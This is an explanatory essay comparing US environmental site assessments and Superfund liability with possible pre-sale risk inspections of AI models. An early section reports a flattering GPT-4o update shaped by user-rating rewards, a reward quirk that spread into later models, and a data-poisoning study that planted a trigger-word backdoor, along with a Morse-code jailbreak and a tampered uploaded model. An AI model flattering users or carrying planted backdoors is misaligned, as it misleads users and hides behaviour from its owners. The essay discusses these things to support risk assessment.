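# Could a standard risk assessment of AI models before a sale work like an environmental site assessment?

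## What a buyer of land and a buyer of an AI model cannot see

Buyers of commercial land in the United States routinely commission an environmental inspection before completing a purchase. In the first stage, a Phase I assessment, the inspector reviews records, interviews people who know the property and walks the site, looking for signs of contamination but taking no samples. If there are such signs, the buyer can order a Phase II assessment, in which a crew samples soil, groundwater or soil vapour. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now also change hands, through company takeovers, licences and free downloads, but their buyers have no comparable routine. Whether a similar inspection routine could work for AI models depends on how similar the two purchases are.

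Buyers of land and buyers of AI models are alike in that the seller may know about defects they cannot see. The seller of an old factory may know where the solvent drums stood, but the buyer sees a paved yard. The developer of a model can look up its training text, the tests staff ran and the results they left out of the announcement, while the buyer sees a model that answers questions well. Either kind of defect can go unnoticed for years. Solvent may take a long time to reach a neighbour's well, and a model may not receive the input that triggers its bad behaviour until long after the sale.

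By then the new owner may have to pay for the cleanup. Under the Superfund law of 1980, ownership alone can make someone liable for cleaning up hazardous substances, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Brownfields All Appropriate Inquiries*. The law on AI models is much less settled. In June 2026, lawyers at the firm Katten warned that "significant latent liability" can pass to a model's buyer if the developer had no clear right to the training data, but they were referring to copyright and database rights, not dangerous behaviour.

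Sellers do not always know about the defect either. A landowner may not know about a leak that a previous owner caused, and a developer can release a model without knowing everything it can do.

### What the buyer of a model receives

A language model consists of code and weights. Microsoft describes the weights as "large tables of numbers". The code uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. A programmer can read the code, but most of the differences in how models behave come from the weights, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them.

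An algorithm sets these numbers during training. Developers start with random values and a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual fragment more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

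Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model first trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A later owner can fine-tune the model again. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and do the same.

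An auditor of ordinary software can search the source code for the line that deletes files, but a model's weights contain no such line. Each weight is a number that affects many replies, and each reply depends on a vast number of weights, so inspecting them does not tell anyone what the model will do when a user types a given sentence. Researchers have partial methods for interpreting the activity inside a running model, but none that yields a full list of its behaviours. Knowing the training data is not enough to predict them either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that a practical theory for predicting which capabilities will emerge in leading models "remains elusive". In practice, a buyer has to run the model and can observe its behaviour only in the situations that somebody thought to try.

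### Three kinds of latent defect

The simplest defect is a dangerous capability that nobody measured, or at least that the seller did not report. On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of a model called GLM-5.2. It published coding scores but no results for cyberattack skills. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, then ran the model on their own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, put the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a model from the US developer Anthropic that was then about five months old. The testers judged that this was probably the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model when GLM-5.2 was released. In one test, the model receives a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can.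 GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 38% for the newer Opus 4.8. It refused none of the ten such tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

The capability was not hard to find. By June 25 two private firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested the model and found it as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai may have had private results too, but someone who downloaded the model on the first day and relied on the developer's published scores would have learned nothing about this capability. By contrast, in August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*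 (2026).

A review of training records might not have revealed a defect of this kind. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, so an inspector who searched the records for hacking training could have been reassured.

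Testing the model is better, though a test score shows only the minimum the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's evaluation captures only what the developer's own elicitation (the prompting or training used to get a model to show its full ability) brought out. Someone with better tools or more computing power may get more. Even the wording of a prompt matters. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5-10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that researchers discovered, only after its release, would give bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code.

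Misalignment is a different sort of defect, in which the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and it can happen without anyone wanting it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. The company's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers.

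OpenAI's checks before launch missed the sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good test results and user feedback. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. A test for flattery would probably have exposed the defect, and a standard inspection could at least reduce the risk of leaving out such a test.

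OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) suggests how far an accidental trait can spread. The company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers outside it. It then appeared in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality but whose fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI's staff found the cause by comparing outputs and reward scores from training, and a buyer who held only the weights would not have had those scores.

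A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted. A particular input, the trigger, sets it off. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how little poisoned text an attacker needs to plant one. They trained 72 models, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "sudo" in angle brackets) and then several hundred fragments of gibberish. A hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

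Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers do not know whether the same number would be enough for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Still, anyone can publish a web page that ends up in training data, so an outsider might plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. Interviewing the developer would then not reveal it, even if the developer answered honestly.

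### Four ways a model changes hands

The form of the deal determines which records the buyer gets, who is left to answer questions, and how far the buyer can examine the weights before committing.

- **Purchase of the whole company.** The buyer takes over the shares and so acquires the weights, the records, the staff's contracts and the company's existing liabilities. Katten's lawyers caution that the price often depends on technical claims that are hard to verify, such as accuracy and robustness. They also point out that the company may retrain its models or alter their safeguards between signing and closing, in which case an earlier inspection would describe a model that no longer exists.
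- **Purchase of assets.** The buyer picks out particular things, for instance the weights, a dataset and some code. The seller's liabilities generally stay behind unless the contract or the law transfers them. So do the training records, if nobody put them on the list.
- **A licence combined with hiring the staff.** The buyer pays for the right to use the model and employs the people who built it, while the original company continues to exist. The people who know most about the model's defects end up working for the buyer, but perhaps only after the money has moved.
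- **Download of open weights.** There is usually no negotiation and often no price. The person downloading accepts a standard licence and may never speak to the developer.

Downloading a model reverses the usual difficulty. Anyone can examine the weights without asking permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but the history may be missing. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries, and that a single participant can introduce a backdoor along the way. The copy may also be mislabeled. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE recalls a demonstration called PoisonGPT, whose creators altered a model to insert lies and uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked just like the genuine one.

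The developer also can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day because it ran the model on its own systems. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### What the comparison depends on

To become routine, model inspections would need three of the conditions under which land inspections did. One is a liability that buyers want to avoid. A land buyer who completes the required inquiry and meets the law's other requirements can gain protection from Superfund liability. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Environmental Site Assessments*, which sets out the Phase I procedure, states that its purpose is to let a buyer satisfy one of the requirements for that protection. The buyer is paying for a legal defence at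 least as much as for information. Many buyers of AI models will not pay for an inspection if owning a defective model carries little liability, or if inspecting it earns no protection.

The inspection must also detect the defect. A laboratory can test a soil sample for a solvent whether or not anyone is using the land that day, but a model's defect may appear only when the model receives a particular input. Microsoft's researchers note that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions". A method that flags most sound models also does not help a buyer decide whether to proceed or what to pay. Without reliable detection, a strong liability rule would still create a market for inspections, but buyers would learn little about the model from the reports.

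Finally, someone has to check the inspectors' work, because the buyer who pays for a report often wants the deal to close, and a quick, thin report costs less than a careful one. For land, the EPA rule sets minimum education and experience for the professional in charge, who must sign a written report and identify any missing information that affects the ability to spot contamination. Those requirements do not ensure that anyone reads the report critically before the sale. A model's buyer would have even more trouble recognising a poor inspection, because judging whether the tests were adequate takes much the same expertise as running them.

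## How Superfund liability made site assessments routine

Liability for contaminated land came before routine site assessments. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after the discovery of severely contaminated places such as Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), Congress wanted the parties connected to such sites to pay for the cleanup, to minimize the cost to taxpayers. The law has never required anyone to inspect land before buying it. Buyers began to do so because an owner could lose a great deal of money and because Congress, in stages, offered protection to buyers who had inspected the land first.

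### Why a buyer who polluted nothing could owe the whole cleanup

EPA's *Superfund Liability* lists the parties that may have to pay. They include companies that arranged for waste to go to the site, transporters that chose the site, whoever owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, and whoever owns or operates it now.

Suppose a plating company poured solvent into the ground behind its workshop in the 1960s, then went out of business and dissolved. In 1983 a furniture dealer buys the building as a warehouse and stores only sofas there. Two years later solvent turns up in a neighbour's well, and the cleanup costs $1.5 million.

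The dealer is liable even if the dealer was careful, because liability is strict, meaning the government need not prove negligence. Liability is also retroactive, so it covers dumping that took place before 1980. Finally, it is joint and several, so where nobody can separate the harm that different parties caused, the government may collect the entire cost from any one of them. That could be the dealer, even if the plating company did all the dumping. The dealer could then sue the others for a contribution, and a court would divide the cost according to what it considered fair, but a dissolved company has nothing to contribute. The government has a trust fund for sites where the liable parties cannot pay or cannot be found, so the fund would not relieve a dealer who is easy to find and able to pay.

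Groundwater may also carry a solvent miles beyond the property line, and the liable parties can have to pay to clean it up wherever it goes. They can also owe money for damage to natural resources and for certain health studies.

The word "strict" does not appear in the law's liability provisions. James MacAyeal, a trial attorney at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, explains in *The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* that the law borrows its standard of liability from a section of the Clean Water Act, which federal courts had already read as strict. He argues that the idea comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine through old shafts that the reservoir's owners had not known about. Under that doctrine, a person is liable for harm from a dangerous thing because of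 their relationship to it, such as owning it, regardless of their conduct. MacAyeal thinks some courts have been wrong to look instead for harm caused by the individual defendant. On his reading, the furniture dealer owes money because it owns the source of the harm.

### How an undefined inquiry became a standard procedure

The 1980 law allowed very few defences. One covered a release caused solely by a third party, provided that the defendant had taken due care and had no contractual relationship with that party. The condition about contracts was meant to stop companies from hiring someone else to do their polluting, but a deed of sale is arguably a contract too. If the plating company had sold the building directly to the furniture dealer, the deed alone might have deprived the dealer of the defence.

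Congress dealt with this in 1986 by creating the innocent-landowner defence. A deed would no longer count against a buyer who acquired the land after the dumping and "did not know and had no reason to know" about it. To show they had no reason to know, buyers had to have made "all appropriate inquiry" into the property's previous ownership and uses.

The amendment barely defined what that meant. It listed five things for courts to weigh: any specialised knowledge the buyer had, whether the price was suspiciously low, what information was reasonably available, how obvious the contamination was, and whether an appropriate inspection could have detected it. These factors help a judge review a past sale, but a buyer couldn't tell from them which records to check or whether walking around the site was enough. A buyer could spend money on an inquiry and learn years later that a court thought it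 inadequate.

ASTM International, a private standards body, published its first standard for Phase I assessments, E1527, in 1993. The standard had no special legal status, so a court could still find it insufficient. But it gave buyers, lenders and consultants a common specification for the assessments, and a buyer who followed it could at least argue that the inquiry matched normal commercial practice.

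A buyer who inspected the land, found contamination and wanted to buy anyway still had no defence. From 1989 EPA offered some of these buyers individual settlements, called prospective purchaser agreements, in which it promised not to sue over existing contamination. At first it did so only in "very limited circumstances" and expected a substantial contribution to the cleanup in return. It loosened the criteria in 1995. Even so, it signed only about 160-170 agreements between 1989 and 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* (2003). Each agreement required a negotiation with EPA, which few property deals can wait for.

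In January 2002 Congress replaced this case-by-case system with a general exemption. The Small Business Liability Relief and Brownfields Revitalization Act protected bona fide prospective purchasers, who may buy land knowing it is contaminated, and contiguous property owners, whose land is contaminated only because a neighbour's pollution spread to it. These protections apply without EPA's approval if the owner meets the conditions. In 2018 Congress extended the prospective-purchaser protection to tenants.

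The 2002 act also required EPA to define the inquiry within two years. The definition had to include ten elements, among them an inquiry by an environmental professional, interviews with past and present owners, and reviews of historical and government records. Congress kept the five factors from 1986 in the list. Until EPA finished, the legal test of a sufficient inquiry for land bought on or after May 31, 1997 was ASTM's procedure, a private document that consultants had been using for nine years.

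EPA missed the deadline by almost two years. After negotiations with interested groups, it published the rule on November 1, 2005, and the rule took effect a year later. EPA recognised the 2005 edition of ASTM's private standard as one way to comply. A buyer may follow the federal rule directly or use a recognised ASTM edition.

Whenever ASTM revises its standard, EPA must decide whether the new edition is good enough to recognise. In March 2022 EPA tried to recognise the 2021 edition, E1527-21, through a shortened procedure, but withdrew after receiving objections. Several commenters complained that EPA would still accept the 2013 edition. ASTM was retiring that edition, and buyers would have had to compare bids from consultants working to different standards. In response, EPA's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022) recognised E1527-21 from February 13, 2023, and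 limited the 2013 edition to one more year, though the notice is inconsistent about whether that year starts at publication or on the effective date.

Since 2000, new editions of E1527 have come out every five to eight years. That may be often enough for assessing solvent contamination, but an AI model can be out of date within months.

The list of things to look for can change faster, because it depends on which substances create liability. EPA has designated PFOA and PFOS, two persistent industrial chemicals, as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, so a Phase I now covers them, according to ERIS, a company that publishes on environmental due diligence. A Phase I generally doesn't cover 6PPD-quinone, a contaminant from tyres, because EPA has not designated it. A buyer can therefore receive a compliant report that does not mention a chemical scientists are worried about.

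### What each defence requires

The defences overlap a good deal but differ on whether the buyer may know about the contamination. The conditions below follow EPA's *Common Elements and Other Landowner Liability Guidance*.

| Condition | Innocent landowner | Contiguous property owner | Bona fide prospective purchaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| May know of contamination when buying | No | No | Yes |
| Inquiry before buying | All appropriate inquiries | All appropriate inquiries | All appropriate inquiries |
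| Date of purchase | After the disposal | No special date | After January 11, 2002, and after the disposal |
| Source of the contamination | A third party alone caused the release | A neighbouring property; the owner did not cause or contribute to it | Disposal by others before the purchase |
| Ties to those responsible | No employment, agency or relevant contractual relationship | Not liable for the cleanup or affiliated with anyone who is | Not liable for the cleanup or affiliated with anyone who is |
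| Duties after purchase | Reasonable steps, cooperation, land-use restrictions; due care and precautions against the third party's foreseeable acts | Reasonable steps, cooperation, land-use restrictions; information requests and legal notices | Reasonable steps, cooperation, land-use restrictions; information requests and legal notices; no obstruction of the cleanup |

"Reasonable steps" means stopping any continuing leak, preventing threatened future leaks, and preventing or limiting people's exposure to what has already escaped. These duties can cost money, and an owner who neglects them can lose the protection, as the buyer in the Ashley II case did. An innocent landowner who later sells the property without disclosing a known release may also lose the defence.

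The owner has to prove every condition. Bodine (2019), in *Enforcement Discretion Guidance Regarding Statutory Criteria for Those Who May Qualify*, an EPA memorandum to its regional lawyers, notes that courts make the final decision. No official certifies the buyer's status at closing, so the buyer may not learn whether the defence holds until there is a lawsuit. Even when a prospective purchaser's defence succeeds, the government can have a claim on the property, known as a windfall lien, if it cleaned the land at its own expense and raised its value. The lien is for the increase in value or the government's unrecovered costs, whichever is less.

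Before 2002, inspecting a site could help or hurt a buyer. A clean report supported the innocent-landowner defence, but a report of contamination ruled it out, and the buyer then had to walk away, negotiate with EPA or accept the liability. The prospective-purchaser defence now lets a buyer benefit from the inquiry whatever it finds, provided the buyer meets the other conditions. Any similar defence for buyers of AI models would have to settle whether it covers buyers who find problems, since a rule that protected only ignorant buyers would discourage careful inspection.

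### Why lenders want the report

Banks also had reason to fear the Superfund law, because a bank that foreclosed on a property could become its owner, and owners are liable for cleanup. Under joint and several liability, the bank could have to pay for the whole cleanup, which could cost more than the original loan.

Congress largely removed this danger in 1996 by exempting lenders that hold ownership mainly to protect their loan and did not take part in managing the property before foreclosure. Banks kept asking for Phase I assessments, which suggests that fear of direct liability was not their only reason. In 2005, a Phase I was still typically a minimum requirement for a loan secured on real estate, according to Mondaq's *New All Appropriate Inquiry Rule to Change Environmental Due Diligence*.

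A bank can lose money on contaminated land without owing the government anything. Suppose it lends $1.4 million against a property that would be worth $2 million if clean. The borrower faces a $1.5 million cleanup and stops paying. If bidders at the foreclosure sale deduct the full cleanup cost, the property sells for $500,000 and the bank is $900,000 short. The Phase I helps the bank decide whether to make the loan and helps the borrower qualify for a defence against Superfund liability, which may keep the borrower solvent.

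The lender's requirement increases the number of site assessments because it applies even to buyers who would not have ordered one on their own. Someone buying an ordinary office building may think contamination very unlikely, but will order an assessment if the bank will not lend without one.

The reports are cheap compared with most commercial property. The consulting firm SCS Engineers, citing data from the property-information company LightBox, puts the price at $1,400 to over $7,500, depending on the property and the complexity of the work. The average fee rose 11% from 2018 to 2023. Writing the report takes more hours than any other part of the job. The firm also warns that consultants who miss something can lose far more than their fee, in some cases hundreds of thousands of dollars.

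LightBox publishes an index of site assessment activity per business day, with the first quarter of 2021 set to 100, which shows changes in activity rather than the number of reports consultants complete. The index rose every quarter from 79.3 at the end of 2024 to 98.0 in the third quarter of 2025. It then eased to 93.6 in the fourth quarter, still 18% above a year earlier, and LightBox (2026) attributes the decline to the usual year-end slowdown. The liability rules did not change nearly that much in a year, so the swing probably reflects the number of property deals, since demand for a routine inspection rises and falls with the market.

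### What the defence is worth

A buyer who believes that a site has a 5% chance of needing a $1.5 million cleanup faces an expected loss of $75,000 (0.05 × $1,500,000). A $7,500 Phase I report costs a tenth of that. If the report brought complete protection, it would pay for itself whenever the chance of such a cleanup was above 0.5%. For a $1,400 report, the threshold would be just under 0.1%.

A report can save the buyer money in two ways. If the inspector finds contamination, the buyer can walk away or negotiate a lower price. If the inspector misses it, the buyer may still have the defence. Without the defence, a report would save the buyer money only if the inspector found contamination.

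To see how this affects demand, suppose that a Phase I costs $4,000 and that inspectors catch half of the contaminated sites. Suppose also that a buyer who is warned of contamination can walk away at no cost, and that the defence always works and costs nothing to keep. The figures are invented, and the assumption about the defence is generous.

| | Former factory | Ordinary office site |
|---|---|---|
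| Chance of a $1.5 million cleanup | 5% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss with no report | $75,000 | $6,000 |
| Value of a report with the defence | $75,000 | $6,000 |
| Value of a report without the defence | $37,500 | $3,000 |

The factory's buyer orders the report with or without the defence. The office buyer orders it only while the defence exists, when the report is worth $6,000 and costs $4,000. Without the defence, buyers would still have suspicious-looking sites inspected, but inspection would no longer be routine unless lenders kept insisting on it. If the defence failed in a third of the cases where the inspector had missed something, the report on the office site would be worth $5,000, still more than its price.

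Suppose *p* is the chance of contamination, *C* is the cost of cleanup and *q* is the share of contaminated sites that inspectors catch. The report is then worth *pC* with a perfect defence and *pqC* without one, so the defence accounts for (1 − *q*)*pC* of its value. The defence makes up a larger share of that value when inspectors catch fewer contaminated sites. If they caught only one in ten, a buyer with a secure defence would still pay up to $75,000 for the factory report, including $67,500 for the defence.

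Heavy demand for Phase I reports is therefore weak evidence that they find contamination well. The same would be true of model inspections if the law gave buyers a strong defence against liability for having one done.

Removing the liability instead of the defence would leave buyers with no Superfund bill to avoid. Neither the information from a site assessment nor the legal protection would be useful for that purpose, but buyers might still want to know about health hazards, building delays or liability under state law.

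### What the liability did to land sales

*The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields* offers a model of why discounting a site's price may not be enough for a sale to go ahead, because the sale can add a defendant. The model addresses an objection to the federal programmes that protect buyers, which is that buyers may not need a defence at all. If everyone knows that a site carries an expected liability of $75,000, the seller can take $75,000 off the price.

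Suppose the company that polluted a site still owns it, and the government has a 50% chance of winning a $1.5 million case against it. The company's expected payment is $750,000. If it sells the land to a buyer with no defence, the government can sue both the seller, who owned the site when the dumping happened, and the buyer, who owns it now. If the government has a 50% chance of winning against each and the outcomes are independent, it has a 75% chance of winning against at least one. Joint and several liability lets it recover the full $1.5 million from either, so their combined expected payment rises to $1,125,000.

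The sale has cost the two companies a combined $375,000. A lower price only changes which of them bears that loss, so the deal makes sense only if the land is worth at least $375,000 more to the buyer than to the seller. If the outcomes tend to go the same way, the extra cost is smaller. A secure prospective-purchaser defence takes the buyer out of the calculation and eliminates the extra cost.

There is some evidence for this mechanism. *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* used the outcomes of federal cases to test whether the government recovers more under joint and several liability, and whether recoveries grow with the number of defendants. It found that joint and several liability increased recoveries. Data on land markets are consistent with this. Sigman's *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* compared US cities under different state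 liability rules. Joint and several liability was associated with lower industrial land prices and higher vacancy rates in central cities, while strict liability had no estimated effect on either. Sellers seem to have absorbed part of the cost through lower prices, but some land still stayed empty. Because this study compares state rules, it gives only indirect evidence about the federal law.

Contaminated land could still be sold, however. Howland's *The Private Market for Brownfield Properties* followed sales in Carroll Camden, an industrial district of Baltimore, from 1990 to 2000. Of the 144 parcels sold, 45 were contaminated or had a history that gave reason to suspect it, and they still sold for positive prices. After the mid-1990s, contaminated parcels sold on the private market at discounts that reflected the contamination and the cost of cleanup. The study covers only one district,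 and completed sales cannot show how many buyers had given up earlier. But these sales came before the 2002 defence existed, so at least some buyers were willing to take on contaminated land without it.

It is harder to say how much the 2002 defence added. The Baltimore sales came too early to show its effect, and Sigman's comparison concerns the liability, not the exemption. More broadly, *Measuring the Social Benefits of EPA Land Cleanup and Reuse Programs* (2014) described empirical research on depressed property transactions as sparse. There is a stronger case that the defence made inspections routine than that it revived the market for contaminated land, because buyers who want the defence have to make the inquiry, whether or not the defence persuaded them to buy.

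## What Phase I and Phase II inspectors do, and what they leave out

Much of the inquiry behind a Superfund defence consists of reading documents. Suppose a company wants to buy a half-acre lot with a row of three shops, now a bakery, a phone repairer and an accountant's office. The middle shop was a dry cleaner from 1958 to 1979, but neither the buyer nor the present owner knows that. Many dry cleaners of that period used tetrachloroethylene (PCE), a solvent that can seep through drains and cracked concrete and stay in the ground for decades.

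The lot is fictional, but the procedure comes from the 2021 edition of ASTM's E1527 standard and the federal rule on all appropriate inquiries, which appears in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries*.

The inspector, whom the rule calls an environmental professional, looks for "conditions indicative of releases or threatened releases" of hazardous substances. The inspector only has to seek out information that is publicly available, obtainable within reasonable time and cost, and practical to review, which would probably exclude a box of uncatalogued letters in a distant archive.

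### Finding the dry cleaner on paper

The historical search has to go back to the first building on the lot, or to the lot's first use for something like housing, farming or trade, though the inspector may use some judgement about how far back to go. The federal rule gives examples of suitable records and leaves the choice open. The lawyer Banks (2023) explains in *The EPA's New Enviro Site Assessment Standard* that ASTM's 2021 edition is stricter, requiring at least four sources for the property and any adjoining ones: aerial photographs, fire insurance maps, local street directories and historical topographic maps.

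Most of these are little help for the three shops. An aerial photograph from 1965 shows a flat roof and some parked cars, and the topographic map shows a built-up area. Fire insurance maps can be very informative, because insurers wanted to know what each building contained, but the last one for this street, from 1951, predates the shops. The 1961 street directory, however, lists a cleaner's at the middle address. Without the directories, an inspector would have concluded that the lot had only ever held ordinary shops.

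ASTM seems to have had such cases in mind. According to Banks, the 2021 edition groups retail use with industrial and manufacturing use because a property listed as a shop may be a dry cleaner.

The inspector also searches government databases for the lot and for the land around it. The distance depends on the type of record, and these are some of the distances in the rule:

| Government record | How far from the lot |
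|---|---|
| Sites on the National Priorities List, EPA's list of the most serious Superfund sites | 1 mile |
| Hazardous-waste facilities under federal orders to clean up | 1 mile |
| Leaking underground storage tanks | ½ mile |
| Landfills | ½ mile |
| Sites in state voluntary cleanup programmes | ½ mile |
| Businesses registered as producing hazardous waste | Adjoining properties |
| Registered storage tanks with no reported leak | Adjoining properties |

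The inspector can change a search distance but has to record the reason, such as groundwater flowing away from the lot on one side. In this case, the search finds a leaking tank at a filling station 900 feet north. The groundwater flows south from the station towards the shops, so the inspector asks the state for the file on the leak.

The databases contain nothing about the dry cleaner, which closed in 1979, a year before businesses began registering with the federal government as producers of hazardous waste. The empty search result is therefore weak evidence that the cleaner produced no such waste. It would be stronger evidence for a business that opened in 1995.

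### Interviews and the site visit

The inspector must interview the current owner and the current occupant. If there are several occupants, the interviews must cover the major ones and any who probably handle hazardous substances or once did. The inspector has to interview former owners, managers and employees only "to the extent necessary" to meet the inquiry's aims. The owner of the shops bought them in 1996 and remembers a video rental store in the middle unit, and the tenants know less about the site's past.

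An inspector who stopped there would have done the required interviews and learned nothing about solvents. But the directory entry gives this inspector a reason to look further, and the inspector traces a woman who pressed shirts at the cleaner's in the 1970s. She remembers that the machine stood against the rear wall and that the staff poured waste water down a floor drain. Under the rule, inspectors weigh each piece of information against the others. Her account is more credible because it fits the directory, although after fifty years she could be wrong about which wall it was.

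If the lot were abandoned and showed signs that strangers had been using it, the inspector would have to interview at least one neighbour who might have seen what happened there.

The site visit includes the buildings and every area where someone may have used, stored or dumped hazardous substances. The inspector views the adjoining properties from the boundary, the street or another vantage point, such as an aerial photograph. The phone repairer's back room has a patch of newer concrete about where the drain would have been. The inspector has to note in the report that a storeroom is locked and nobody can find the key.

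Inspectors may skip the visit only in unusual circumstances, such as when they cannot reach a remote site despite honest efforts. They must then view the land some other way, document what they tried and comment on how the missing visit affects their conclusions. A seller's refusal to let them in does not count as an unusual circumstance, so it may prevent the buyer from qualifying for a defence.

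### What the buyer has to do

The buyer is responsible for part of the inquiry. Unless the inspector has done so, the buyer has to search for environmental cleanup liens, which are claims recorded against a property for the cost of cleaning it. The buyer also has to take account of any specialised knowledge they have. If the company buying the shops also runs a chain of laundries, its managers might recognise an old vent pipe that a developer would ignore. The inquiry is incomplete unless its results reflect that knowledge.

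If the seller is asking $900,000 and similar lots nearby sell for $1.2 million, the buyer must also consider whether contamination explains the $300,000 difference. There may be an innocent reason, such as a seller who needs cash quickly.

Finally, the buyer and the inspector both have to consider what people in the area commonly know. They might ask neighbours or local officials, or look through old newspapers.

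Buyers must make these inquiries, but under the eCFR text they "may" share the results with the inspector and don't have to. A buyer could withhold the low price, and the inspector would write the report without one of the more useful clues. The buyer would still have to show later that they had considered the price themselves.

### Recognized environmental conditions and data gaps

The main product of a Phase I is a list of recognized environmental conditions. *Final(ly) Adoption by the US EPA of Revised Standards and Practices*, an article from the North Carolina law firm Ward and Smith, quotes the definition from ASTM's 2013 edition. Under that definition, hazardous substances or petroleum products must be present on the property, or probably present, along with a release to the environment, conditions that indicate a release, or a material threat of a future release. The 2021 edition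 still includes likely presence but specifies more closely when it applies.

There was a dry cleaner at the shops, a former employee describes pouring waste down a drain, and someone has since replaced the concrete. Most inspectors would probably list a recognized environmental condition on those facts, even though nobody has found any PCE there. If they had only the directory entry, two competent inspectors might disagree about whether to list one.

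If somebody has already dealt with a release, the inspector may put it in a different class:

- A *historical* recognized environmental condition is a past release that has since been cleaned up well enough for unrestricted residential use, by the regulator's criteria. If the state had supervised the removal of all the contaminated soil in 1990, the shops might qualify.
- A *controlled* recognized environmental condition is a release that the regulator has allowed to remain in the ground under certain conditions. The state might have left some solvent under the floor and barred anyone from drilling a well, for example.

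The classes matter to the buyer because a controlled condition comes with restrictions that the new owner has to follow. A classification can also go out of date. Under the 2021 edition, inspectors should consider current regulatory standards when they judge an old cleanup, so one that satisfied the state in 1990 may not count as "historical" now. Inspectors do not have to report a small amount of contamination that would not generally threaten health or the environment.

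The inspector also has to report data gaps, which the federal rule defines as required information that the inspector or buyer could not obtain "despite good faith efforts". For the shops, the locked storeroom is a data gap, and so are the missing street directories from 1963 to 1969, when another business could have used one of the units.

For each gap that affects the ability to spot a release, the inspector should name the sources they tried and comment on how much the gap matters. The missing directories matter little if an earlier and a later volume show the same tenants, but the locked storeroom matters more because it backs onto the wall where the machine stood. If the gaps prevent the inspector from forming an opinion, the inspector has to state that clearly in the report. ASTM's 2021 edition has a separate category for significant data gaps.

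Documenting data gaps may be the part of the procedure that would transfer most easily to AI models. An inspector who could not see a model's training data could record that, name the people they had asked and explain which conclusions the gap weakened. But a land buyer can fill many gaps by sampling, which the rule allows.

### The inspector's signature, and how long the report lasts

To qualify as an environmental professional, a licensed engineer or geologist needs the equivalent of three years' full-time relevant experience, as does someone with a government licence to perform these inquiries. A person with a science or engineering degree needs five years, and anyone else needs ten. Less experienced staff can do much of the work under supervision. The definition does not require the inspector to be independent of the buyer.

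The inspector signs two declarations, neither of which guarantees that the land is clean. In the first, they state that, to the best of their knowledge, they meet the rule's definition of an environmental professional. In the second, they state that they are qualified to assess a property of this type and history, and that they carried out the inquiry as the rule requires.

The whole inquiry must take place within one year before the purchase. The interviews, lien search, government records review, site visit and inspector's declaration must be no more than 180 days old. Their limit is shorter because conditions at the site can change between the inspection and the closing, while historical sources such as a 1961 directory stay the same.

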